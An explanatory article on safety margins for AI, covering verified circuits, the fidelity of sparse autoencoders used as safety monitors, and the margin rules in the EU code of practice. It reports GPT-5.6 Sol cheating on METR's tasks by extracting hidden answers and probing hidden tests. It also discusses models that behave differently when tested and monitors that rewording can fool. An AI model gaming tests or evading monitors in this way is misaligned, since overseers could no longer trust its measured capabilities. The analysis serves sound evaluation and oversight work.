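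Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up. They suggest future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates would make the margin much smaller, but they would no longer rule out the harmful combination. Engineers who use the knockdown factor for thin cylinders also rely on something weaker than a proof, but they have decades of test results to set its size.

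### Proofs about circuits

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and other mathematical group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs gave meaningful bounds and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. The main obstacle to using the proofs on larger networks is that people have written them by hand. One alternative is to build the proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal activity using a limited number of features.

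*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Both matter because checking every sequence gives the tightest possible bound without any explanation.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automate another part of the work. They look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task while the rest is held at fixed values. The usual method removes components one at a time and checks on sample inputs that the logits stay within a chosen tolerance. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier to prove that the tolerance holds for every small change to the chosen images.

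Each method produced 100 circuits for each set of images. All the circuits found by proof stay within the tolerance for all such changes, and the table shows how often the circuits found by sampling do.

| Images | Sampled circuits within tolerance | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time to find by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
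| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit. Most of the circuits it produced failed, although they had passed on the samples. Adding between one and three components on average fixed this. The additions made the circuits only slightly larger, but the increase in computing time was not small.

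The tolerance serves as e. If it applies to each logit and the circuit's output gap is more than twice the tolerance, the full network makes the same choice as the circuit for every input in the proven region. But the region is small and contains only slightly altered versions of the chosen images. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

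### The same choice for different reasons

Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to compare definitions of a minimal circuit. The example also shows that proving a circuit agrees with a network does not prove it is the only circuit that does. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals x₂. It has six components, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One component is x₂, so on its own it reproduces the network perfectly. Another is x₁, and a third is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. Together, those two also reproduce the network perfectly.

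Both circuits have zero error on every input, so no margin could separate them. Yet one explains the network as copying x₂, and the other as combining both inputs so that x₁ cancels out. Including more of the real network doesn't necessarily make a circuit more accurate either. A circuit made of the x₂ and x₁ components is wrong half the time, although it contains more of the original than the x₂ component alone.

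A bound on the logits does answer some questions about the reasons for a network's decision. If a surrogate for a loan-approval network ignores the applicant's postcode, and its logits are proven to be within e of the original's for every applicant in a stated range, then changing only the postcode within that range can move any logit of the original by at most 2e. If the surrogate's output gap is more than 2e, changing the postcode can't change the original's decision. But the original may still compute something from the postcode and cancel it later, as the toy network can with x₁, and that cancellation may fail outside the stated range.

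*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) addresses, for finite sets of experiments, the open question of how much experiments can establish about a network's inner workings. If a safety case claims only that a network won't choose a certain output, the margin belongs in the output gap, provided that someone can bound e. The gap doesn't help to show that a language model refuses a request because it recognises the danger and not because the wording resembles a test, since both reasons can produce the same logits on every input that anyone has checked.

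## Interpretable replacement networks in language models

Researchers look inside a language model to find out why it refuses a request, because its logits can't show this. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so many researchers train an interpretable replacement network that describes part of the model's activity with labelled features. An auditor might use one to check whether features about growing bacteria are active while the model reads a suspicious request.

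The auditor's conclusion then depends on how well a surrogate matches the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists the fidelity of such surrogates as an open problem and false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then passes the list through a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It adds both results to the list. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token.

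A sparse autoencoder takes the list at one point in the model, h, and tries to reproduce it:

SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) scores each feature by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in h and adding a constant. The function φ sets most scores to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 highest. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) rebuilds h by multiplying each active feature's fixed pattern of numbers by its score and adding up the results. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time.

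A transcoder has the same form but a different target:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

A transcoder learns to approximate an MLP's calculation, whereas an autoencoder only learns to copy its input. Researchers train both to keep the error small while using few features. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising texts that activate it.

These equations don't ensure that the features are the ones the model uses. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the extreme example of a replacement network in which the constants on a few harmless features are so large that the same features are active for every input. An auditor would see these reassuring features whatever the model was doing. Plausible labels aren't strong evidence that the model uses the features either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025)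 cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

### Average measures of fidelity

The simplest measures compare the reconstruction with the original numbers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses two common ones:

error ratio = average length of the error / average length of the original

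explained variance = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance of the original from its mean

The chess network's replacement layers had an error ratio below 0.3 and explained variance above 0.6. Both figures measure average performance on randomly sampled data.

Even a small reconstruction error can matter a lot if it affects something the model relies on. Researchers therefore put the reconstruction back into the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. How good the reconstruction looks depends on the scale used to report the loss. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3 bits, which means it gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 8, and replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 13 bits. A reconstruction with a loss of 4 bits then "recovers" 90% of the difference, although it halves the probability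 of the right token.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) criticises this kind of score and instead estimates the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, inserted autoencoders at different layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They averaged each prediction equally with a uniform guess, which limits the loss to about 18 bits. The original model's loss was 5.3 bits, and uniform guessing would give 17.

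| Layer with the autoencoder | Same most likely token as the original | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.7 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.9 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 |

Even in the best of these layers, the two models differed on a third of tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the same rule for keeping the highest scores to every autoencoder, including any trained with a different rule. This may have made some results worse.

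### Error terms in circuit tracing

Anthropic researchers developed a method that removes the disagreement for one input at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the largest of these. The result gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the rate would probably be higher on easy text.)

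To study a single prompt, the researchers run the original model and record the difference between each reconstruction and the true MLP output. They add this difference back as an error term for every token and layer, and keep the original's attention patterns fixed. The patched network then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. They can trace how each feature contributed to the answer and draw the result as a graph.

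An error term corrects one input that someone has checked, so it can't serve as a margin, which has to cover inputs that nobody has checked. Similarly, the two-second rule for drivers gives a gap at 60 mph that is 19 metres shorter than the stopping distance. Adding 19 metres makes the gap exactly right at that speed, but it is still 14 metres too short at 70 mph and is 11 metres too long at 50 mph.

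The error terms are also unexplained, so in the graphs they influence other nodes but have no inputs. Sometimes this hardly matters, but in one case Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request to write a program that steals passwords, disguised with scrambled words. The model refused, but almost every node for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

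The patched network can match the original's output on a prompt without computing it in the same way, so the researchers made the same small change inside both networks and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong many layers later.

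### What a synonym can change

A replacement network used to support a safety decision should give the same interpretation of a text when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five small models, using sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence, they picked an ambiguous word and looked at the 20 highest-scoring features at that word. They then changed the words before it by replacing one with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.

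Overlap is the number of features in both sets of 20 divided by the number in at least one. If the two sets share s features, the overlap is s/(40 − s). The table shows the worst layer of each model's autoencoder.

| Model | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
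| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means the two sets share roughly eight or nine features, and 0.05 means about two. GPT-2's transcoder did much better than its autoencoder, with an overlap of 0.70 for one synonym and 0.38 for a full rephrasing. But in Gemma 2 2B, the transcoder did worse.

To get these figures, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the variants of a sentence, noted the lowest and highest value of each activation, and searched for the worst point in the box formed by these ranges. If two variants give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. With hundreds of activations, almost none of the box's corners will correspond to a sentence. The table therefore shows how far the overlap can fall within the box, and real paraphrases may lower it less.

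The same caution applies to their most striking example, the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, such as mould growth and cell biology. A search designed to suppress these features found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight, and features for professional accountability and mathematical operations had appeared. The search covered a region based on harmless swaps, such as "somebody" for "someone". The result shows that the reading can fail close to real inputs, but not that this swap would deceive an auditor.

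### A proven bound for one layer

A low overlap may also be correct, because the model itself may treat the two wordings differently. Ladner and Althoff therefore also ask how closely the replacement network follows the model across the whole set of inputs. They call it δ-equivalent if, for every point in the set,

|original − replacement| ≤ δ for each number in the output

The original is h for an autoencoder and MLP(h) for a transcoder. This is a worst-case bound, set by the largest error in any one of GPT-2's 768 numbers.

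Finding the smallest valid δ exactly is usually too hard, so they enclose it between two bounds. A search for the worst point in the box gives a lower bound, because the true maximum error is at least as large as any error the search finds. A verifier gives an upper bound. It computes the range of every feature's score, then replaces φ with a straight line plus an allowance for the difference, which limits the error for all points in the box at once. The verifier took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

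For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a δ below 1. The error grew in later layers. Both bounds rose, so the growth wasn't only a weakness of the verifier. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features, the typical bounds at layer 1 were:

| Change to the sentence | Lower bound on δ | Upper bound on δ | Features that may or may not be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
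| All content words | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Full rephrasing | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

This autoencoder keeps only the 32 features with the highest scores. With full rephrasings, the verifier could not determine for almost any feature whether it would be kept. It could still bound the total error, but the upper bound was ten times the lower bound.

### Training with the bound in mind

Like the Airbus researchers with their shifted loss, Ladner and Althoff then made the quantity they wanted to bound part of the training loss. Their loss penalises the ordinary reconstruction error and the size of the set of possible errors. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, this reduced the verified upper bound by about 90%.

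The reduced bound was still large. Its median was about 50 in the published tests of the retrained autoencoder, and it exceeded 870 for a quarter of the sentences. By comparison, the box for a typical sentence extended no more than 0.69 either side of its centre in any of the 768 numbers. An auditor could hardly call the autoencoder faithful based on this bound, although the actual worst error may be much smaller.

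Retraining also made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate near ordinary inputs while reducing its errors further away, as shifting does to a braking-distance network. In a separate test with boxes of fixed size, the original autoencoder had the better bound for the smallest box, at 11 compared with 30, and the retrained one was better only in larger boxes.

The reading improved less than the bound did. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible score. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test. The test is strict because it counts every competing feature at its highest possible score, even if no single input could produce all those scores at once. More than three may therefore stay in the top 20 in practice.

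Ladner and Althoff think that GPT-2 itself is a likely cause of the instability. It changes its most likely next token for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful replacement network should reflect such changes. But without separate results for the other 79%, where the token stays the same, it is hard to tell how much of the instability comes from the model.

Each bound also covers only one layer. To cover the whole model, the researchers would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the set of inputs verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified sets are about five times too small, and enlarging them makes the bounds much looser. In the fixed-size tests, making the box five times as wide raised the retrained autoencoder's median bound from 95 to about 18,000. The researchers suggest more precise verification and retraining the language model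 itself, but they have not yet connected the bounds across layers.

### Four places for a margin

A safety argument that uses a replacement network could apply its margin to one of at least four quantities. The table briefly covers each.

| Quantity | Conservative direction | Available bound | Can later layers amplify the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | None | Proven for one layer and a small set of inputs | Yes |
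| Score of a warning feature | Lower alarm threshold | Exact range for one layer and a small set of inputs | No |
| Output gap | Wider required gap | None for a whole language model | Yes |
| Probability of a forbidden behaviour | Higher estimate | Statistical, and tighter without the surrogate | Yes, but testing the output includes the effect |

**Reconstruction error.** An engineer can make a braking distance estimate safer by increasing it, but no shift is safe for 768 numbers whose effects depend on later layers. The best available margin is a limit on δ, and a limit that is harmless in one layer may be too loose in another. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that reconstruction errors from layers 4 and 8 of Llama-3-8B grew severely within one or two layers, while those from layer 24 onwards hardly grew. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2, so there is no general rule about which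 layers are safe.

Ladner and Althoff found later layers less faithful, which seems to contradict this, but the two teams measured different things. An error late in the model may be large where it occurs but has few layers left in which to grow. An auditor who chose a layer by δ could therefore make the opposite choice from one who chose by the effect on predictions.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations perfectly using very different features, so even zero error doesn't determine how to interpret the activations. Suppose the activations vary only along one direction, north. One autoencoder could have a feature pointing almost due east and another almost due west, both turned 10 degrees towards north. When the two are equally active, east and west cancel and only north remains. A second autoencoder could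 do the same with features pointing almost straight up and down. Both would reproduce every activation, but the similarity between their sets of features would be only 0.03 out of 1.

Experiments that remove features could also mislead researchers. Removing the western feature leaves the eastern one uncancelled, which produces an error almost three times the size of the original activation. A researcher might conclude that the western feature was very important to the model, although the model used only north. A margin on reconstruction error would not prevent this mistake.

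**The score of a warning feature.** Here the designer can choose a safe direction. If an alarm sounds when the feature's score exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests at the cost of more false alarms. (For a feature that reassures the auditor, such as one that indicates a refusal, the safe direction is the opposite.)

A monitor can calculate the score directly from the original model's activations. It doesn't use the decoder, so reconstruction errors don't affect the score, and neither do later layers. If each number in h can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most

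ε × (sum of the sizes of the feature's weights)

Suppose a dangerous request scores 6, the weights have an average size of 0.03, and ε is 0.1. With 768 numbers, the score can change by at most 2.3, so a threshold of 3.7 catches every variation in the box. If ε is 0.5, the score can change by up to 11.5, and the threshold would have to be −5.5. The alarm would then sound for many requests on which the feature is not active.

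This bound does not measure whether the feature represents the danger. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". They found no feature active on all twelve, because each covered only some of the contexts. A single warning feature could miss dangerous requests in the same way. They also mislabelled several features for simple addition when they relied on example texts alone, although arithmetic is much easier to check than harmful intent.

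A designer would therefore need to calibrate the threshold on requests known to be dangerous. Setting it at the lowest score among 59 of them gives 95% confidence that the alarm catches at least 95% of such requests, by a rule that criticality engineers also use. But this holds only for requests similar to those 59, and an attacker will look for different ones. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current autoencoders aren't robust enough to serve as reliable monitoring tools.

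The output-gap rule requires a bound on the difference between the logits of the original network and its replacement. No one has proved such a bound for a whole language model, and it would have to account for all the amplification of errors between the replaced layer and the output.

The calculation is easiest if the autoencoder comes after the last layer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the difference between two logits is then a weighted sum of the final activations, after the model has rescaled them. If there are 768 activations, each off by at most δ after rescaling, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, the difference can change by up to 77δ. With δ = 0.1, the gap between the logits has to exceed 7.7, which means that the chosen token must be over 2,000 times as probable as the next most probable one. With δ = 1, the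 required gap is 77, which is unrealistically large. A harmful answer also consists of many tokens, so the gap would have to be large enough at every step where a different choice could matter.

Matching answers are weak evidence that two models share the same reasons. Chlenski and colleagues asked eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time to see how the answers changed. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting a sentence in one explained only 45% of the variation in those effects in the other. Part of the agreement on answers arises because the models often answer correctly, and the difference narrows when the researchers account for this. These were separate models, not replacement networks, but an auditor who infers shared reasons from a replacement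 network's matching answers faces the same problem.

**The probability of a forbidden behaviour.** Overestimating this probability is conservative, and statistics can bound it. A bound through the surrogate would be

probability for the original ≤ probability for the surrogate + probability that they disagree

At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the model with the autoencoder chose a different token from the original a third of the time. Even if the model with the autoencoder never produced a forbidden token, this formula would give an upper bound of one third on how often the original does. Testing the original directly gives a much tighter bound. If it behaves acceptably on all of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, its rate of forbidden behaviour on prompts from the same source is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

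Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found the same when they bounded average loss. With 10,000 text samples, the direct bound for the original model was 5.5 bits, while the bound through the autoencoder at layer 30 was 7.9. At layer 4, the surrogate's loss of 15.7 bits is already 10.4 above the original's, and the formula adds that difference again. The resulting bound of about 26 bits is far worse than random guessing. They propose the method as a test of whether the autoencoder preserves enough of the model's predictions, not as the best way to bound the model's loss.

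For a claim about behaviour alone, the surrogate makes the margin worse. It could still help an auditor find prompts that might cause the forbidden behaviour, to test on the original model. The warning feature seems the most promising place for a margin, because its score has a safe direction and comes directly from the original. The main uncertainty is whether the score indicates danger, and only labelled examples or experiments on the original can reduce it.

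### Features that the replacement lacks

If a language model represents the idea that someone is testing it, but the replacement network has no feature for that idea, an auditor could lower every alarm threshold to zero and still miss it. A larger margin helps when a known quantity may be wrong by some amount, but here there is no quantity to apply it to. Structural engineers face the same difficulty with the unknown failure mechanisms Hansson describes.

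Ladner and Althoff raise this objection themselves. They reply that if the difference between model and replacement stays large despite training, that suggests the replacement has too few features. Developers could then add features until the difference is small, since a wide enough network can in principle approximate any such function.

The reply is right about large differences, provided they are real. A large upper bound may only mean that the verifier was imprecise, so a large error found by a search is better evidence. Such an error shows that the replacement omits something or gets something wrong, but not what that is or whether it matters for safety.

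A small difference is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. With a δ of 50, a missing feature that changes each number by 5 could easily go unnoticed. Even a δ of zero wouldn't prove that nothing is missing. The autoencoder with no feature for north reproduces north perfectly by combining two other features, but an auditor who reads their labels learns only about east and west. Verification-aware training may make missing features harder to notice. It reduced the average number of active features in the GPT-2 autoencoder from 74 to 14, which makes the description easier to read but leaves fewer features to carry the same information.

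The measured difference also depends on which sentences are verified. If a model has learned to behave differently when a particular phrase appears, and no verified sentence is close to that phrase, the feature for it may never affect the measured difference. Circuit tracing, by contrast, produces error terms for any prompt that someone runs, but those terms give no information about other prompts.

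An auditor could at least use the error terms to decide when not to trust a reading. On the disguised request for a password-stealing program, the features explained almost nothing, so a rule that rejects any graph dominated by error terms would have rejected that one. Unlike the collision-avoidance system for drones, a language model has no stored table to fall back on, so the auditor would have to block the request or rely on a safeguard that doesn't use the replacement network.

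## The safety margin in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice promise to include a safety margin when they decide whether an advanced AI model's risks are acceptable. The code lets them choose the size of the margin and the quantity it applies to.

The code was published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models and deals with "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.

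In Measure 4.1, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, have developers set tiers for each of these risks, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Developers then judge whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to suit the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

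- the sources of risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as tests that don't bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), or the poor record of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which someone may get around, switch off or subvert.

Under-elicitation, such as using poor prompts or leaving out a useful tool, leads testers to underestimate a model's capabilities. The error is in a known and unsafe direction, like classical theory's overestimate of the strength of a thin cylinder.

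A single margin may also have to cover several of these problems at once. Suppose a tier begins at a test score of 60%, and the developer treats anything below 50% as acceptable. A model scores 49%, but better prompting would have added 6 points, and a tool that users connect to it later adds another 6. The 10-point margin covers either problem alone, but together they raise the model's score to 61%. A margin on a capability test also doesn't account for safeguards that fail, so the developer needs at least one other margin for those.

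### A voluntary code and a binding law

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed, as Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and its Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, although Samwald and colleagues note that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers have to explain how their own measures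 satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and access.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned model safety and independent evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients.

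In a Model Report, a signatory must justify why the risks are acceptable, give "details of the safety margins incorporated", and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report normally reaches the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The code also allows developers to express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", although the margin between two such words can't be measured.

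### An older model as the reference

A safety margin also appears in the code's rule for models that resemble an earlier one. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. The developer is then exempt from several duties for that model, including updating its report regularly and, in some cases, giving outside evaluators access.

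Here the developer uses the older model, the reference, as a stand-in for the new one. The developer has to keep a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information about the reference. Yet the benchmark rule also lets the new model score slightly higher than the reference, within a negligible error. If the reference scores 60% and the new model 61%, with a measurement error of 2 points, the new model might pass under the benchmark rule. A developer who wanted a 3-point safety margin would accept the new model only if it scored 57% or less. The stricter reading seems to fit the purpose of a margin better, but the rule doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

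The reference may also be less well tested than the name suggests. A model that was on the market before the code came out can qualify without going through the code's full assessment, provided that the developer knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A margin on the difference in benchmark scores doesn't cover a risk that both models share.

### Capability, test score or time

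METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025. When METR first compared such policies in August 2024, all those it studied used capability thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five of the policies with Measure 4.1, but two of them predate the code's final text, which was published in July 2025. OpenAI's version dates from April and Anthropic's from May. Meta's came out four days after the code, xAI's in August and Google DeepMind's in September.

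METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, shows more concretely where a margin could go. It describes the commitments of an imaginary developer, and METR doesn't present it as a recommendation. In the summary of the August version, the developer applies margins "based on uncertainty levels" but doesn't give their size. One possible tier for cyberattacks does have a numerical threshold, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at offensive cyber challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

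A developer could apply a margin to this tier in at least three ways. It could lower the capability threshold and act at four hours instead of eight, a factor of 2. It could lower the test score threshold and act when the model solves 30% of the eight-hour challenges instead of 50%. Or it could base the margin on a calculation of how far the model might advance before the next assessment.

The part of the margin that covers time between reports is the easiest to justify with a calculation. The code generally requires an updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models. Suppose the limit is set at challenges that take 8 hours, and that better prompting, new tools and more computing power double the length of the challenges a model can solve every four months. In six months that length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the developer should act once the model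 solves challenges of about 2.8 hours. If the test might also underestimate the model by a factor of 2, the limit falls to 1.4 hours.

Other people can check both factors, although the first assumes steady growth and the second needs evidence from repeated testing. The November version of METR's template also includes lighter tests during development, including at every doubling of effective compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods). A margin based on that interval has to cover the largest advance that one doubling might bring, and a sudden jump could exceed the margin.

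### Treating a model as more dangerous than the evidence shows

A developer can also be cautious without using a number. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, as "High" in cyber capability even though it had not definitively found that the model had reached that level. This was the cautious choice because a higher classification normally brings stricter safeguards.

A numerical margin can lead to this kind of decision. With the 2.8-hour limit above, a developer would treat a model measured at 3 hours as having reached the eight-hour tier, and anyone who knew the limit could predict the decision for the next model from its measurement. If the developer decides only that it can't rule out the higher tier, the decision may be just as sound, but an outsider doesn't know how much weaker the evidence would have to be for the developer to choose the lower tier.

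Precautionary classification is useful where the measurement is poor, since it doesn't require an estimate of how wrong the test is. But if users can easily get around the higher tier's safeguards, moving the model up a tier achieves little, and the developer still needs a margin in case those safeguards fail.

### One model with three time horizons

A numerical margin requires a measurement that stays roughly the same across the reasonable choices a tester could make. In June 2026, METR published a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that did not meet this condition.

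METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Its suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup.

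| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same in every row and only the scoring rule differs. The interval in the first row doesn't include the 71 hours in the second because it reflects the uncertainty from limited data under one rule, not the choice of rule. Running more tasks could narrow each interval without bringing the three estimates closer together.

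METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a much narrower range of 75 to 350 minutes.

Counting every cheating attempt as a success can overestimate a model's ability, because a model that steals an answer may be unable to do the work. Overestimating a dangerous capability is the safer error, but METR's suite doesn't give reliable results anywhere near 270 hours. Counting every attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. The right rule may also depend on the risk. Skill at breaking into a test environment is directly relevant to cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence that a model can do research.

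A developer that had set a tier at 40 hours and wanted a margin large enough to cover the choice of scoring rule would divide by 24, giving a limit of 1.7 hours under METR's usual method. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have exceeded that limit, although METR considered the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be more useful than such a large factor.

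METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

The rate of cheating would also be a poor quantity to apply a margin to. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A lower observed rate could mean either a safer model or a less effective test, so neither an overestimate nor an underestimate of the rate is clearly conservative.

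### Whether anyone can check a margin in words

METR's conclusion illustrates why a qualitative margin can be reasonable. It rests on several kinds of evidence that have no common unit, and on a wide gap between what the model seemed able to do and fully automated research. Multiplying 11.3 hours by 2 or 3 would have produced a number with little justification. Doorn and Hansson defended safety factors in building design on similar grounds, and the nuclear industry's margin of 0.05 also comes from judgement.

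But an inspector can check whether a plant subtracted 0.05, regardless of who chose that number or why. Nobody can check whether a developer kept a margin that it describes only as "appropriate". The developer can also decide after testing how much caution is appropriate. Airbus's engineers could similarly have chosen a shift to suit their calibration data, but they had a theorem to correct for that choice.

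The code gives regulators some means of checking. A developer must adopt its criteria for acceptable risk at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more or test the model itself. However, the code explicitly requires details of the margins only in the Model Report, which a developer can write after seeing the results. Judging a qualitative argument also takes skilled staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staffing and budget looked inadequate.

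Outside evaluators don't fully solve this either. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR didn't change its conclusions because of this requirement. But it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A developer could make a qualitative margin easier to check by stating in advance which results would change its decision. For example, it could promise to add safeguards if any reasonable way of counting cheating attempts puts a model's time horizon above 40 hours. Two of the three counting methods put GPT-5.6 Sol above that threshold, so the developer would have had to add safeguards. It would not have needed to decide which figure was right, and an inspector could have checked whether it kept its promise.

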